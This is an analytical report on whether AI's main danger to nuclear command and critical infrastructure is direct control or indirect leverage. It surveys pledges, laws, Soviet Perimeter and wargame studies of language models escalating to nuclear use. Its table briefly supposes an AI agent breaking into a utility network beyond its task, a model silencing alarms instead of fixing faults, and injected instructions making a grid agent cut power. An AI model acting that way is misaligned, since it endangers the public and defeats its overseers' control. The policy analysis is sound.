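# AI, weapons and critical infrastructure: is the main risk direct control, or hacking and deception?

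## The question and the systems it concerns

Many proposals for preventing a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) begin by denying it control over nuclear launches, power grids and water plants. Critics argue that most of the danger would remain, because AI can still help people hack these systems or hack them itself, deceive the staff who run them, and push states towards war even when humans make every decision.

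The proposed access ban is a law, pledge or engineering rule that would keep AI from operating a given system. It addresses direct control, in which somebody has given an AI system the authority or technical ability to operate a weapon or infrastructure system. Its critics are concerned about indirect leverage, in which nobody has given AI control of a system but it still affects that system by hacking, deceiving people or changing how states act.

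The two camps overlap. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which grew out of a workshop of thirty specialists, recommends barring AI from launch authority, but it also warns about AI that only gives advice. Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang, in the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024), want every nuclear power to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an action before the system can take it, but they describe several paths to nuclear escalation that this precaution would not block. A few analysts want to delegate nuclear decisions to machines, but most of the debate is about how much of the danger a ban would address, which depends on how the systems work.

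### From warning to launch

Nuclear command and control consists of the sensors, communications, procedures and people through which a state detects attack and orders or withholds nuclear use. The American version is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) summarises the military's requirements for them as "always/never": the weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and must never go off by accident or without that order. Other states have built theirs differently. India and Pakistan, for example, place nuclear decisions under collective bodies that their prime ministers chair.

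The American chain begins with infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a missile's engines almost instantly, and ground radars, which can confirm a missile in mid-flight about ten minutes after launch (Knight-Boyle, 2025, *All the King’s Weapons*). Teams at Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, and at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command, then report how confident they are that an attack is under way. They compare satellite and radar data because the two rely on different physical principles, so a single fault is less likely to produce false readings in both.

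If the warning still seems credible, officers bring increasingly senior people, and eventually the president, into an emergency conference, where he receives a briefing on prepared strike options. The president alone decides. No law requires him to consult anyone or choose one of the prepared options, and he may wait. Experts estimate that he has less than ten minutes before the ability to respond is at risk, and he may decide before radars have provided any information beyond the first satellite alert.

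To order a nuclear launch, the US president proves his identity with a code printed on a card. The Pentagon's command centre then converts the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which it can send within a minute. Launch crews compare the codes in the message with codes from a locked safe. Each squadron of fifty land-based missiles has five crews of two officers. Only two crews need to turn their keys, so the launch could go ahead even if the other three refused. Land-based missiles can leave within two minutes of the order and submarine missiles after about fifteen, and nobody can recall them once they are launched.

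AI could be used at every link of this chain, and older automation is already used at several. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, traces automatic recognition of missile plumes back to the satellites of the 1970s. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States uses rule-based software to combine early-warning data, but it is unclear whether the system uses any generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. Decision support, which is software that sorts information, gives assessments or proposes options to a person who decides, fits most naturally at the briefing. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, report that command centres already run programs that lay out options and their consequences. They expect AI to re-rank strike options continuously as new intelligence arrives. Much of the detail is secret, so part of their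 account is inference.

Further down the chain, software already composes the authenticated message once a human has decided, and AI could route it around jamming. At the weapon itself, AI might help check that a command is genuine. Hays sees a difficulty with this, because the designers of the electronic locks on US warheads meant them to slow the process and leave room for a last human check. The remaining link is the decision itself, which the existing pledges on nuclear launch address. Hays writes that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points.

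### From operator screen to pump

An industrial control system consists of the computers and networks that run a physical process, such as pumping water or switching power. It is a type of operational technology, which the US standards institute NIST defines as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment. Other types include building automation and electronic door access.

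Suppose an operator at a water plant wants to raise the water level in a tank. She enters the new level on her screen, and the plant's network carries it to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that operates equipment such as pumps, valves and relays. The PLC starts the pump and stops it when a sensor in the tank shows that the water has reached the new level. On a power grid, the device being controlled would be a switch instead of a pump.

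A nuclear launch requires people to act at several steps, and it doesn't happen if they do nothing. In a water plant, by contrast, a PLC opens and closes valves all day without anybody's approval, and people step in when something looks wrong. "Keep a human in the loop" therefore describes how nuclear launch already works, but requiring human approval for every pump action in a water plant would forbid ordinary automation that has nothing to do with modern AI.

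*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US cyber-security agency CISA and eight partner agencies, describes where AI is used in these systems. Pumps and sensors mostly supply data for training models. Some modern programmable logic controllers (PLCs) run small, pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or hold the equipment in a known safe state. At the operator's screen, AI monitors for early signs of equipment trouble and alerts staff. Across a whole site, it predicts maintenance needs and recommends actions to operators. Large language models, and AI agents that can act by themselves, typically run on the business network, further from the equipment, and may use data exported from the plant.

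That distance protects the plant only if the networks are separate. An attacker who can reach a PLC directly does not need the operator's screen. The strongest separation is an air gap, which physically isolates a computer or network from the internet and other networks. Knight-Boyle writes that older US nuclear systems were largely invulnerable to cyberattack because they had no internet connection, and that modernisation will make them more exposed.

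### Four degrees of access

"Giving AI access" can mean several things, and the disputes over bans are hard to follow without separating them.

With **no connection**, an AI system receives no data from the plant or weapon system and sends nothing to it or its staff. With **advice only**, the AI may read data and make recommendations, but a person has to carry them out through separate controls. With **action with human approval**, the AI prepares the command, and the plant or weapon system executes it once a person approves. With **action without approval**, the AI issues commands by itself, though a supervisor may be able to interrupt it.

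An AI that can act with human approval already has direct control, because it has the technical means to operate the equipment. A rule that requires only a human in the loop therefore still permits some direct control, since it forbids only unapproved action. A stricter ban would limit AI to giving advice, and the strictest would disconnect it from the equipment.

The boundary between advising and deciding is less clear than these definitions suggest. The Federation of American Scientists contrasts a green box on a screen that reads "missile fueling identified" with a flashing red one that reads "missile launch preparation detected". Both are advice, but a president with only a few minutes to decide would probably treat them differently. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgment, makes the boundary even less clear. The Soviet officer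 Stanislav Petrov resisted this bias in 1983, when his warning system showed several American missiles on their way and he correctly judged that it was a false alarm. The Federation treats his behaviour as rare and hard to count on.

When an AI adviser misleads the person making the decision, this report counts the harm as indirect leverage, because the AI gave advice but did not control the weapon.

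### Routes and causes

Direct control and indirect leverage are routes to harm, whatever its cause. A machine error, a human attacker, or an AI pursuing an aim its developers did not intend can cause harm by either route.

| Cause | Direct control | Indirect leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Machine error | A model that runs a pump has grown inaccurate since the plant changed its process, and it overfills a tank. | A warning model mistakes a conventional strike for the start of a nuclear attack, and the president's advisers believe it. |
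| Human attacker | Someone slips hidden instructions to an AI agent that operates grid switches, and the agent cuts the power. | Attackers with no access to a plant use AI to write scripts that break into its PLCs. |
| Unintended aim | An AI that engineers trained to keep alarms few learns to silence the alarms and leaves the faults alone. | An AI agent working on some unrelated task breaks into a utility's network because the access is useful to it. |

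The PLC script example is real. In August 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) and four other US agencies published *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), which describes attackers aiming AI-written scripts at controllers in energy, water and other sectors. The agencies judge that the attackers are doing reconnaissance and preparing for later disruption. The other five examples are hypothetical, but most reflect known weaknesses. CISA lists models drifting out of date and attackers injecting instructions, and the Arms Control Association worries that warning software could learn the wrong lessons from simulated attacks.

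We need to distinguish the route from the cause because a safeguard usually addresses only one of them. Better testing reduces machine error wherever the model is used, but does little against a determined intruder. An access ban closes a route, but only for those who obey it. A utility can keep AI away from its pumps, but an attacker can still target them using an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

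Some harm fits none of the three causes. Suppose a state uses AI to find another state's mobile missile launchers, and the software works as its makers intended. The other state may now doubt its second strike, meaning its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The Arms Control Association thinks such a state might respond by keeping more warheads on missiles that it could launch on warning. That would make a false alarm more dangerous, even though nothing malfunctioned and nobody hacked anything. This is also indirect leverage, because the harm comes through how states act.

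### What "main risk" can mean

People who disagree about the main risk are sometimes answering different questions. They may mean the most likely harm, the largest expected loss (the probability of a harm multiplied by its size), or the part of the risk that a given policy would remove. Someone choosing between policies needs to know the last of these.

These can point in three directions. Take some numbers invented purely for illustration, covering ten years:

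- AI-assisted hackers have a 1 in 2 chance of causing a water-system failure that kills 20 people. The expected loss is 10 deaths.
- AI advice has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misleading leaders into a nuclear war that kills 100 million. The expected loss is 10,000 deaths.
- An AI system with launch authority has a 1 in 50,000 chance of starting the same war. The expected loss is 2,000 deaths.

The hack is by far the most likely harm, but misleading advice carries the largest expected loss. Suppose every state would obey a ban on AI launch authority, and the best available reform of AI advice would cut the danger from misleading advice by only a tenth. The ban would then prevent 2,000 expected deaths and the reform 1,000, so the ban would do more good even though it addresses a smaller danger. The reform would do more good if it could cut its danger by more than a fifth, or if states that ignored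 the ban accounted for more than half of the danger from AI launch authority.

Two complications affect the third meaning in particular. First, a ban's benefit depends on how likely the event would be without it. If states would have kept AI away from launch decisions anyway, a ban removes little risk, however terrible the event it forbids. Second, a broad ban may shut out AI that helps. Hays thinks well-designed AI could make warning data clearer and so give leaders more time to confer, and any safety lost by banning such AI has to be subtracted from the ban's benefit.

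## What existing bans cover and what they leave open

The danger an access ban removes depends on what it forbids and whom it binds. Governments have so far adopted no rule that keeps AI out of nuclear command and control entirely. Su and Chernavskikh (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, found no framework dedicated to AI and nuclear weapons, only initiatives that mostly aim to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. The main rules for AI in power grids and water plants also allow its use, under conditions that operators must meet.

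### The nuclear pledges

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, commits the United States, without exception, to keep a person "in the loop" for every action "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on starting or stopping the use of nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, then at the White House, had suggested in mid-2021 that the United States promise not to use AI for nuclear decision-making. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former officials, he recalls that people at the Pentagon found the idea weird. He thinks it got into the review almost because they had bigger things to argue about.

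The word "informing" makes the pledge unusually broad. Read literally, it requires human involvement when warning teams assess satellite data and when officers brief the president, as long as those steps are critical to his decision. It still allows AI in those steps. McGuire says people often misstate the policy as "no AI" in nuclear command and control, which he calls "profoundly wrong" because he expects AI to help greatly with early warning. In March 2026 the commander of Strategic Command called AI and machine learning "now integral" to the command's mission, according to *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Daryl Kimball, Arms Control Association, 2026).

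The sentence binds only the US executive, and a later president can replace it, though none has yet. Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control director at the National Security Council who was interviewed with McGuire, says a Pentagon spokesperson under the Trump administration described the position as unchanged. France and the United Kingdom made a similar promise in July 2022, when they joined the United States in a paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The three countries pledged to keep "human control and involvement" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out their decisions on nuclear use.

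China's commitment is narrower. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). This wording doesn't cover the information that goes into the decision or how the decision is carried out. AI could interpret the radar data, rank the strike options and transmit the order without either state breaking its word, as long as a person made the choice. Vaddi counts it as a win to get the same sentence into both governments' accounts of a meeting, but he "wouldn't call it an agreement".

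Donald Trump and Xi returned to the subject in September 2026. According to the Chinese account of their meeting, they affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". In its own account, the United States announced a dialogue on "Super Intelligence" and a channel for reporting incidents. Lonergan points out that these arrangements include no means of enforcement or verification. She thinks it is more useful to judge them as confidence-building measures (voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other) than as arms control.

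The US Congress made it US policy, in section 1638 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2025, that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" (quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*). The section lists three safeguards: the functioning of the weapons, the validation of orders from command authorities, and the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires "positive human actions". Vaddi thinks this goes further than the Posture Review. He reads it to mean that if a president delegated part of a nuclear operation to a regional commander, that commander would also have to be in the loop.

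Section 1638 also allows AI in early warning and strategic communications, according to *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision. The section has little legal force. Its heading, as recorded in ETO AGORA's *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act*, begins "Sense of Congress", a form that legislators use to state a view without creating an enforceable duty. A 2023 bill that did not become law would have been easier to enforce, because it prohibited spending federal money on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system, and auditors can trace spending.

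The broadest text that any intergovernmental body has adopted is the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (resolution 80/23, 2025). The Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

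The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Some accounts give 115 to 8, which was the committee vote in November. Six of the nine opponents listed by the United Nations have nuclear weapons: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. No nuclear-weapon state voted in favour, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from the Singaporean research school RSIS.

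France and the United Kingdom voted against a text that cites their own pledge of human control, so the "no" votes do not prove that the governments that opposed it want machines to make launch decisions. On the same day in committee, the United States also opposed a companion resolution on military AI in general, saying that it risked leading to "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology (Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The votes still limit what resolution 80/23 can achieve, because General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, whatever verb they use, and this one relies on voluntary reporting by states "without prejudice to national security". The pattern had not changed by December 2026, when the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control over them, as Periódico Zócalo's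 *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* reported, at a conference that the nuclear powers did not attend.

### Proposals that reach further

Two proposals from 2026 also address AI that is not connected to a weapon. More than 200 Nobel laureates, AI researchers, religious leaders and nuclear experts met at the Vatican in July and issued the Rome Declaration, whose full text is the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026). They say the final decision to launch "should never be made by an automated system" and call for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. They also want governments to prevent malicious uses of AI in cyber operations and attacks on critical nuclear infrastructure, to review how vulnerable nuclear forces are to manipulation by AI, and to give leaders more time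 to decide.

The declaration is not binding, and a treaty based on it would need a test for what counts as "reckless". States might disagree, for example, about whether letting a language model summarise warning data for a president is reckless or prudent modernisation. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) quotes Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, who considers the declaration "a useful starting point" whose value depends on governments turning it into rules.

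The other proposal would apply only to the United States and China. *Advancing human control of military AI* (Brookings, September 2026), by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, sets out American and Chinese views on possible commitments. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Sisson proposes that only humans should have authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. She argues that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the victim might be unable to tell an accident from a deliberate attack.

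Jiang proposes explicit red lines that would bar AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons and from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. They would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same phrase to justify different levels of autonomy. Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals.

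Even if both did, Sisson's rule would restrict only who may start an attack. A human officer could still order an AI-enabled attack on a power grid without breaking the rule. The rule also would not bind criminals or states that had not joined the deal.

### Checking compliance

International restrictions on AI would be hard to verify. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not the software that ranks a president's options, and Vaddi notes that militaries keep the details of how they integrate AI secret. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) also recognises this difficulty and recommends that states manage the risk through self-imposed limits.

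Restrictions on how armed forces behave would be easier to monitor than restrictions on what software they own. A navy can see whether an underwater drone is shadowing its submarine without knowing what program steers the drone. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), suggests regulating conduct instead of software. Its model is the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft at sea.

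They also suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, since nobody is thought to operate one yet. The ban might have to cover every autonomous vehicle that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, or a state could evade it by classifying its drones as conventional. Armed forces that accepted the ban would then have to give up much more than it first appears to require.

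Checking is more practical within a single country. The United States carried out a fail-safe review of its nuclear forces in 2022, and Su and colleagues want future reviews to look for technical failures in AI models. Such a review can reassure a government about its own systems, but a rival nation learns nothing from it unless the government shares the results and the rival believes them.

### Rules for power and water

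The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies advises operators of industrial equipment to follow four principles: understand the technology, consider whether AI suits the plant, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and fail-safe mechanisms. The agencies assume that many operators will use AI, and they focus on how to do so without losing control of the process. No one inspects for compliance or penalizes operators who ignore the advice, but a utility can make parts of it binding on its suppliers by writing them into contracts.

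The European Union's AI Act of 2024, which is binding law, classes some uses of AI as high-risk. These include AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Companies may still sell and use such systems, but they must manage the risks, keep records, ensure accuracy and cybersecurity, and design the systems so that people can oversee them.

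The Act's critical infrastructure category covers only safety components, meaning those that directly protect equipment or people but that the infrastructure can function without. One of the Act's examples is a system for monitoring water pressure. Software that only schedules pumps to save electricity may therefore fall outside the category, and components used solely for cybersecurity are excluded. The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover AI in nuclear command.

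Compliance with the AI Act is easier to check than compliance with any of the nuclear pledges. The company that supplies an infrastructure system assesses it first. National authorities can then demand the company's documents and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large firm. The original text applied these duties from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest. If the later date applies, European utilities and their suppliers do not have to comply yet.

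Su and colleagues see the Act as a possible model for nuclear regulators, who could set higher standards for AI in nuclear systems even when the work is classified.

### Which degrees of access the rules reach

The table compares these texts across the four degrees of access. "Bars" means the text rejects that degree of access for the purpose shown, even if nobody can enforce it. The "no connection" column covers AI that has no authorised link to the system but might attack it from outside.

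| Text | No connection | Advice only | Action with human approval | Action without approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Out of scope | Conditions, if critical to the president's decision | Conditions | Bars for critical actions |
| Biden–Xi statements, 2024 | Out of scope | Out of scope | Conditions: a human decides on nuclear use | Bars for the decision on nuclear use |
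| Section 1638, 2024 | Out of scope | Conditions: AI should not weaken safeguards | Conditions | Bars for carrying out the president's decision ("should not") |
| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | Out of scope | Conditions: human control and oversight | Conditions | Bars for starting a decision on nuclear use |
| Rome Declaration, 2026 | Bars malicious cyber operations | Conditions: no "reckless integration" | Conditions | Bars for the final launch decision |
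| Sisson and Jiang's proposals, 2026 | Bars attacks that no human has ordered | Out of scope | Conditions: "meaningful human control" | Bars for the decision on nuclear use |
| CISA and partners' guidance, 2025 | Out of scope | Conditions | Conditions | Conditions |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Out of scope | Conditions for safety components | Conditions for safety components | Conditions for safety components |

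None of these measures bars AI from giving advice. The infrastructure rules also do not bar AI from acting without human approval, which is unsurprising because much of a water plant already runs without it. Only the two proposals from 2026 deal with attacks from outside, and neither binds any government.

### What "human in the loop" means

For nuclear weapons, most of the conditions in the table require some form of human control, but governments do not agree on what that means. The Arms Control Association describes the traditional meaning of "human in the loop" as a person who checks and analyses what the warning systems report, deals with technical faults, and makes the launch decision. A person who only presses "approve" on a machine's conclusion would not meet that standard, but could still satisfy the words "human control over the decision".

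The existing wordings apply differently to a hypothetical case from Vaddi, in which a president approves "option 1A" and autonomous weapons already in the region then find and strike the targets without further approval. He stresses that no American nuclear delivery system works this way today. The arrangement seems to fit the Biden–Xi statements, since a human decided to use nuclear weapons. Under the Posture Review, the answer depends on whether choosing each target is an action "critical" to executing the order. Section 1638 looks hardest to satisfy, because it calls for positive human actions in the execution itself. McGuire would insist that a human make the initial decision but expects commanders would delegate much of what followed, perhaps to AI.

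Su and colleagues reviewed official positions and found no shared definition of "human in the loop", "human on the loop" (where a person supervises and can intervene), "human control" or "meaningful human control". Much of their evidence comes from UN talks on conventional autonomous weapons. Russia argued there that it is inappropriate to discuss "forms and degrees of human involvement". The United Kingdom said that involvement would vary with the weapon and the setting, and the United States largely avoids the word "control" and prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment". The meaning of "nuclear command, control and communications" also varies. In China it refers mainly to software for command-and-control systems, while in the United States it also includes infrastructure for warning, planning and managing the forces.

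American and Chinese experts in an unofficial dialogue had enough trouble with vocabulary that they wrote parallel lists of terms. Brookings published the American list as *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*. Some officials from states without nuclear weapons object to promises of human control because they worry that such promises make it look legitimate for humans to use nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues report that this resistance led the United States to drop the principle of human control from its 2023 declaration on military AI.

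In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Kimball writes that the human-in-the-loop principle, "while necessary, is insufficient", because it comes with no agreed definitions, rules or means of holding anyone accountable. He also criticizes the nuclear-weapon states for never having held sustained talks on how to put it into practice. Saltini and Pan argue in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024) that, without benchmarks and a governance framework, such commitments are "little more than an illusion of safety". Automation bias could also leave a person making the decision only formally.

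Defenders of the pledges reply that even a vague promise can set a norm for later rules to build on. In May 2024, Paul Dean, then a State Department arms control official, urged China and Russia to adopt human control, calling it "an extremely important norm of responsible behavior," according to *U.S. Wants China to Pledge It Won't Let AI Control Nuclear Weapons*. China did so six months later. By the end of 2025, an idea that had puzzled the Pentagon in 2021 was American policy, a joint position with two allies, a position shared with China, and the subject of a statement by Congress and a UN demand. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) adds that armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now would not be out of date within months.

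That history only partly supports the defenders. The pledge spread, but the version China accepted dropped the words about informing and executing, the part that covered AI advice. The norm also has not spread to other weapons. UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 with an agreement to keep talking, which American and Russian opposition had weakened, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

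The pledge may also have been easy to give. McGuire argues that the United States would gain little from automating the launch decision, because it trusts its officers to carry out a president's order and has extensive plans for losing its leaders. If so, the pledge itself changed little. A norm would change more in a state with a motive to automate. McGuire thinks only Russia has built an automated system of this kind, because it feared that a first strike would kill its leaders and because it trusts its own people less. Su and colleagues list Russia among the states with no clear official position on AI in nuclear weapons. The commander of its missile forces has said that replacing a human in the decision to use them is "currently impractical", a judgment about today's technology that does not rule out automation later.

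## What could go wrong if AI is given control

The case for treating direct control as the main danger is that an AI system with authority over nuclear weapons could cause a catastrophe through a single mistake, with no hostile aim, whereas a hacker has to get into a system first and a deceiver has to be believed. Nobody could recall the missiles, and people might not have time to step in. In an interview recorded in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, said that a launch decision took 13 seconds to get from Moscow to every launch site in the country.

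The argument is strongest for nuclear weapons, because a failure at a power station or water plant would rarely cause harm on that scale. How much it should count depends on whether any state would give a machine so much authority, as the Soviet Union came close to doing.

### The Soviet dead hand

In the 1970s Soviet planners devised a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to retaliate even if a first strike killed their leaders. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, interviewed Russians who had designed and operated it, checked key details with US officials, and described how it works in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993).

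In a crisis, the General Staff switches the system on by sending a radio station near Moscow part of the code that unlocks the missiles. Equipment at the station watches for nuclear explosions nearby and for a break in communications with the General Staff. If it detects both, it composes a launch order and transmits it through a buried antenna to special rockets as far as 600 miles away. These rockets launch automatically and fly over the missile fields for half an hour, broadcasting the order. The nuclear missiles then launch without any action by their local crews. In November 1984, US intelligence tracked an exercise in which one of these rockets relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which launched.

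Perimeter, as Blair describes it, used sensors and fixed rules, with nothing like a modern AI model. But it shows how far a government was willing to automate a launch.

Accounts differ on how automatic the system was. Blair writes that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. Korobushin said in 1992 that a combination of light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger the system, with "no need for anyone to push a button". Valery Yarynich, who helped build it, described a system that was not fully automatic, according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, say that it would pass launch authority to a relatively junior officer on duty. Two other Soviet insiders, Andrian Danilevich and Viktor Surikov, said that the leadership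 had considered an automatic system and rejected it. Surikov even said that it did so on Korobushin's advice.

Most later accounts say that a person takes the last step. If they are right, Perimeter is a case of action with human approval, and it would satisfy a rule that required only a human in the loop. But the officer in the bunker would have little information beyond the system's own sensor readings and a dead telephone line. Depp and Scharre note that Russian officials called the system "combat ready" in 2011 and said in 2018 that it had been "improved". It is unclear what the improvement was or whether it involved AI.

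When an interviewer asked Korobushin whether an earthquake could set off Dead Hand, he replied that the system was switched on only in a crisis. That reduces the risk in peacetime, but a false trigger would be most dangerous during a crisis. The two main checks are also less independent than they look, because one nuclear explosion near Moscow, perhaps an accident, could both trigger the sensors and cut the communications. The think tank RAND treats a false attack indication from Dead Hand as one of three main pathways to an inadvertent nuclear conflict.

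Perimeter may also have reduced the risk of a hasty launch, because a leader who knows that retaliation is guaranteed can wait to see whether a warning is real instead of launching before the missiles arrive. But it may also have added the risk of an automated launch, and nobody has the data to say which effect was larger.

The problem could also be solved without machines. Blair reports that the United States gave military commanders advance authority to retaliate in similar circumstances from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s.

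### The Patriot shoot-downs

The Patriot, an American air defence system, shows how automation can fail even when its operators can overrule it. On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Tornado did not answer the battery's identification signal, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. A British inquiry found that their training had concentrated on recognising threats and had done little to prepare them for false alarms. On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

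Depp and Scharre stress that humans were in the loop both times. The operators did not fully understand their highly automated system, so they were "not effectively in control". No hacker was involved, and nobody wanted to hit a friendly aircraft. Depp and Scharre think it is unrealistic to expect a person to watch a machine for hours, then spot its mistake and take over.

The comparison with nuclear launch is limited because a Patriot crew has to act before a real missile can destroy the battery, whereas an American launch decision passes through several teams and a president who may choose to wait. But the incidents show that human approval offers little protection if the person approving has no independent information and little time to look for any.

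### What simulated crises show

Nobody can observe an AI system making real nuclear decisions, so researchers have put language models in charge of fictional countries. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), an influential early study, tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, eight copies of one model led eight countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues cautioned that their prompts probably affected the results and that the study was not strong evidence of how such agents would behave in general.

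A King's College London study, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), attracted much more attention in February 2026. In it, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21.

On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Each side had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw a description of each option but not its assigned number, which was 450 for "limited nuclear use" (a tactical strike on a military target) and 1,000 for full strategic war.

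Payne reports that 95 per cent of the games, or 20 of the 21, "saw tactical nuclear use (450+)". The university's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gave the same percentage for threats. The paper also includes that figure, reporting that both sides made nuclear signals in 95 per cent of games. The count of nuclear use may be somewhat too high, because two of the options above 450 are only threats to attack cities, so a game could pass the threshold without a nuclear strike.

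All-out nuclear war happened three times in the simulations, but a model chose it only once, and that was Gemini. The other two cases came from a rule that simulated accidents by giving nuclear-level actions a 5 to 15 per cent chance of moving one to three steps up the ladder. The rule turned two lesser choices by GPT-5.2 into full-scale war. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. Payne told Axios that the models "are sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026).

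The rules and prompts gave the models reasons to use nuclear weapons. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game. Threats to destroy cities counted for much less until somebody had used a nuclear weapon, so a model could make its threats carry full weight by striking first. Players in one scenario read that success required "decisive nuclear action", and players in another read that backing down would make their allies defect. A human player who took these instructions at face value might also have escalated.

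The 95 per cent figure also counts games rather than individual choices, which may make nuclear use look more frequent than it was. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total, with two models choosing on each turn, so an average game contained about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 10 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, about 96 per cent of games would include at least one. The models' choices were not independent, but the calculation shows why the figure does not mean a model would choose a nuclear strike 95 per cent of the time someone asked it what to do.

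Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked single questions and found far lower rates. They gave eight models 76 escalation scenarios in which real countries were the decision-makers. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose actual use most often, at 1.9 per cent, but was also the most likely to choose no escalation at all. The answers were also unstable. When the researchers put the same question to a model five times, changing only the order of the options, it gave the same answer all five times in only 43 per cent of cases.

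Small changes in a model's instructions can greatly change how much it escalates. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran part of the Rivera game with one small model, Mistral-7B. They added fewer than 50 words asking it to think about de-escalation, which cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear strikes. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. But a model this sensitive to its prompt could presumably also be pushed towards escalation, and in a real crisis the prompt would include alarming intelligence that nobody had tested the model on.

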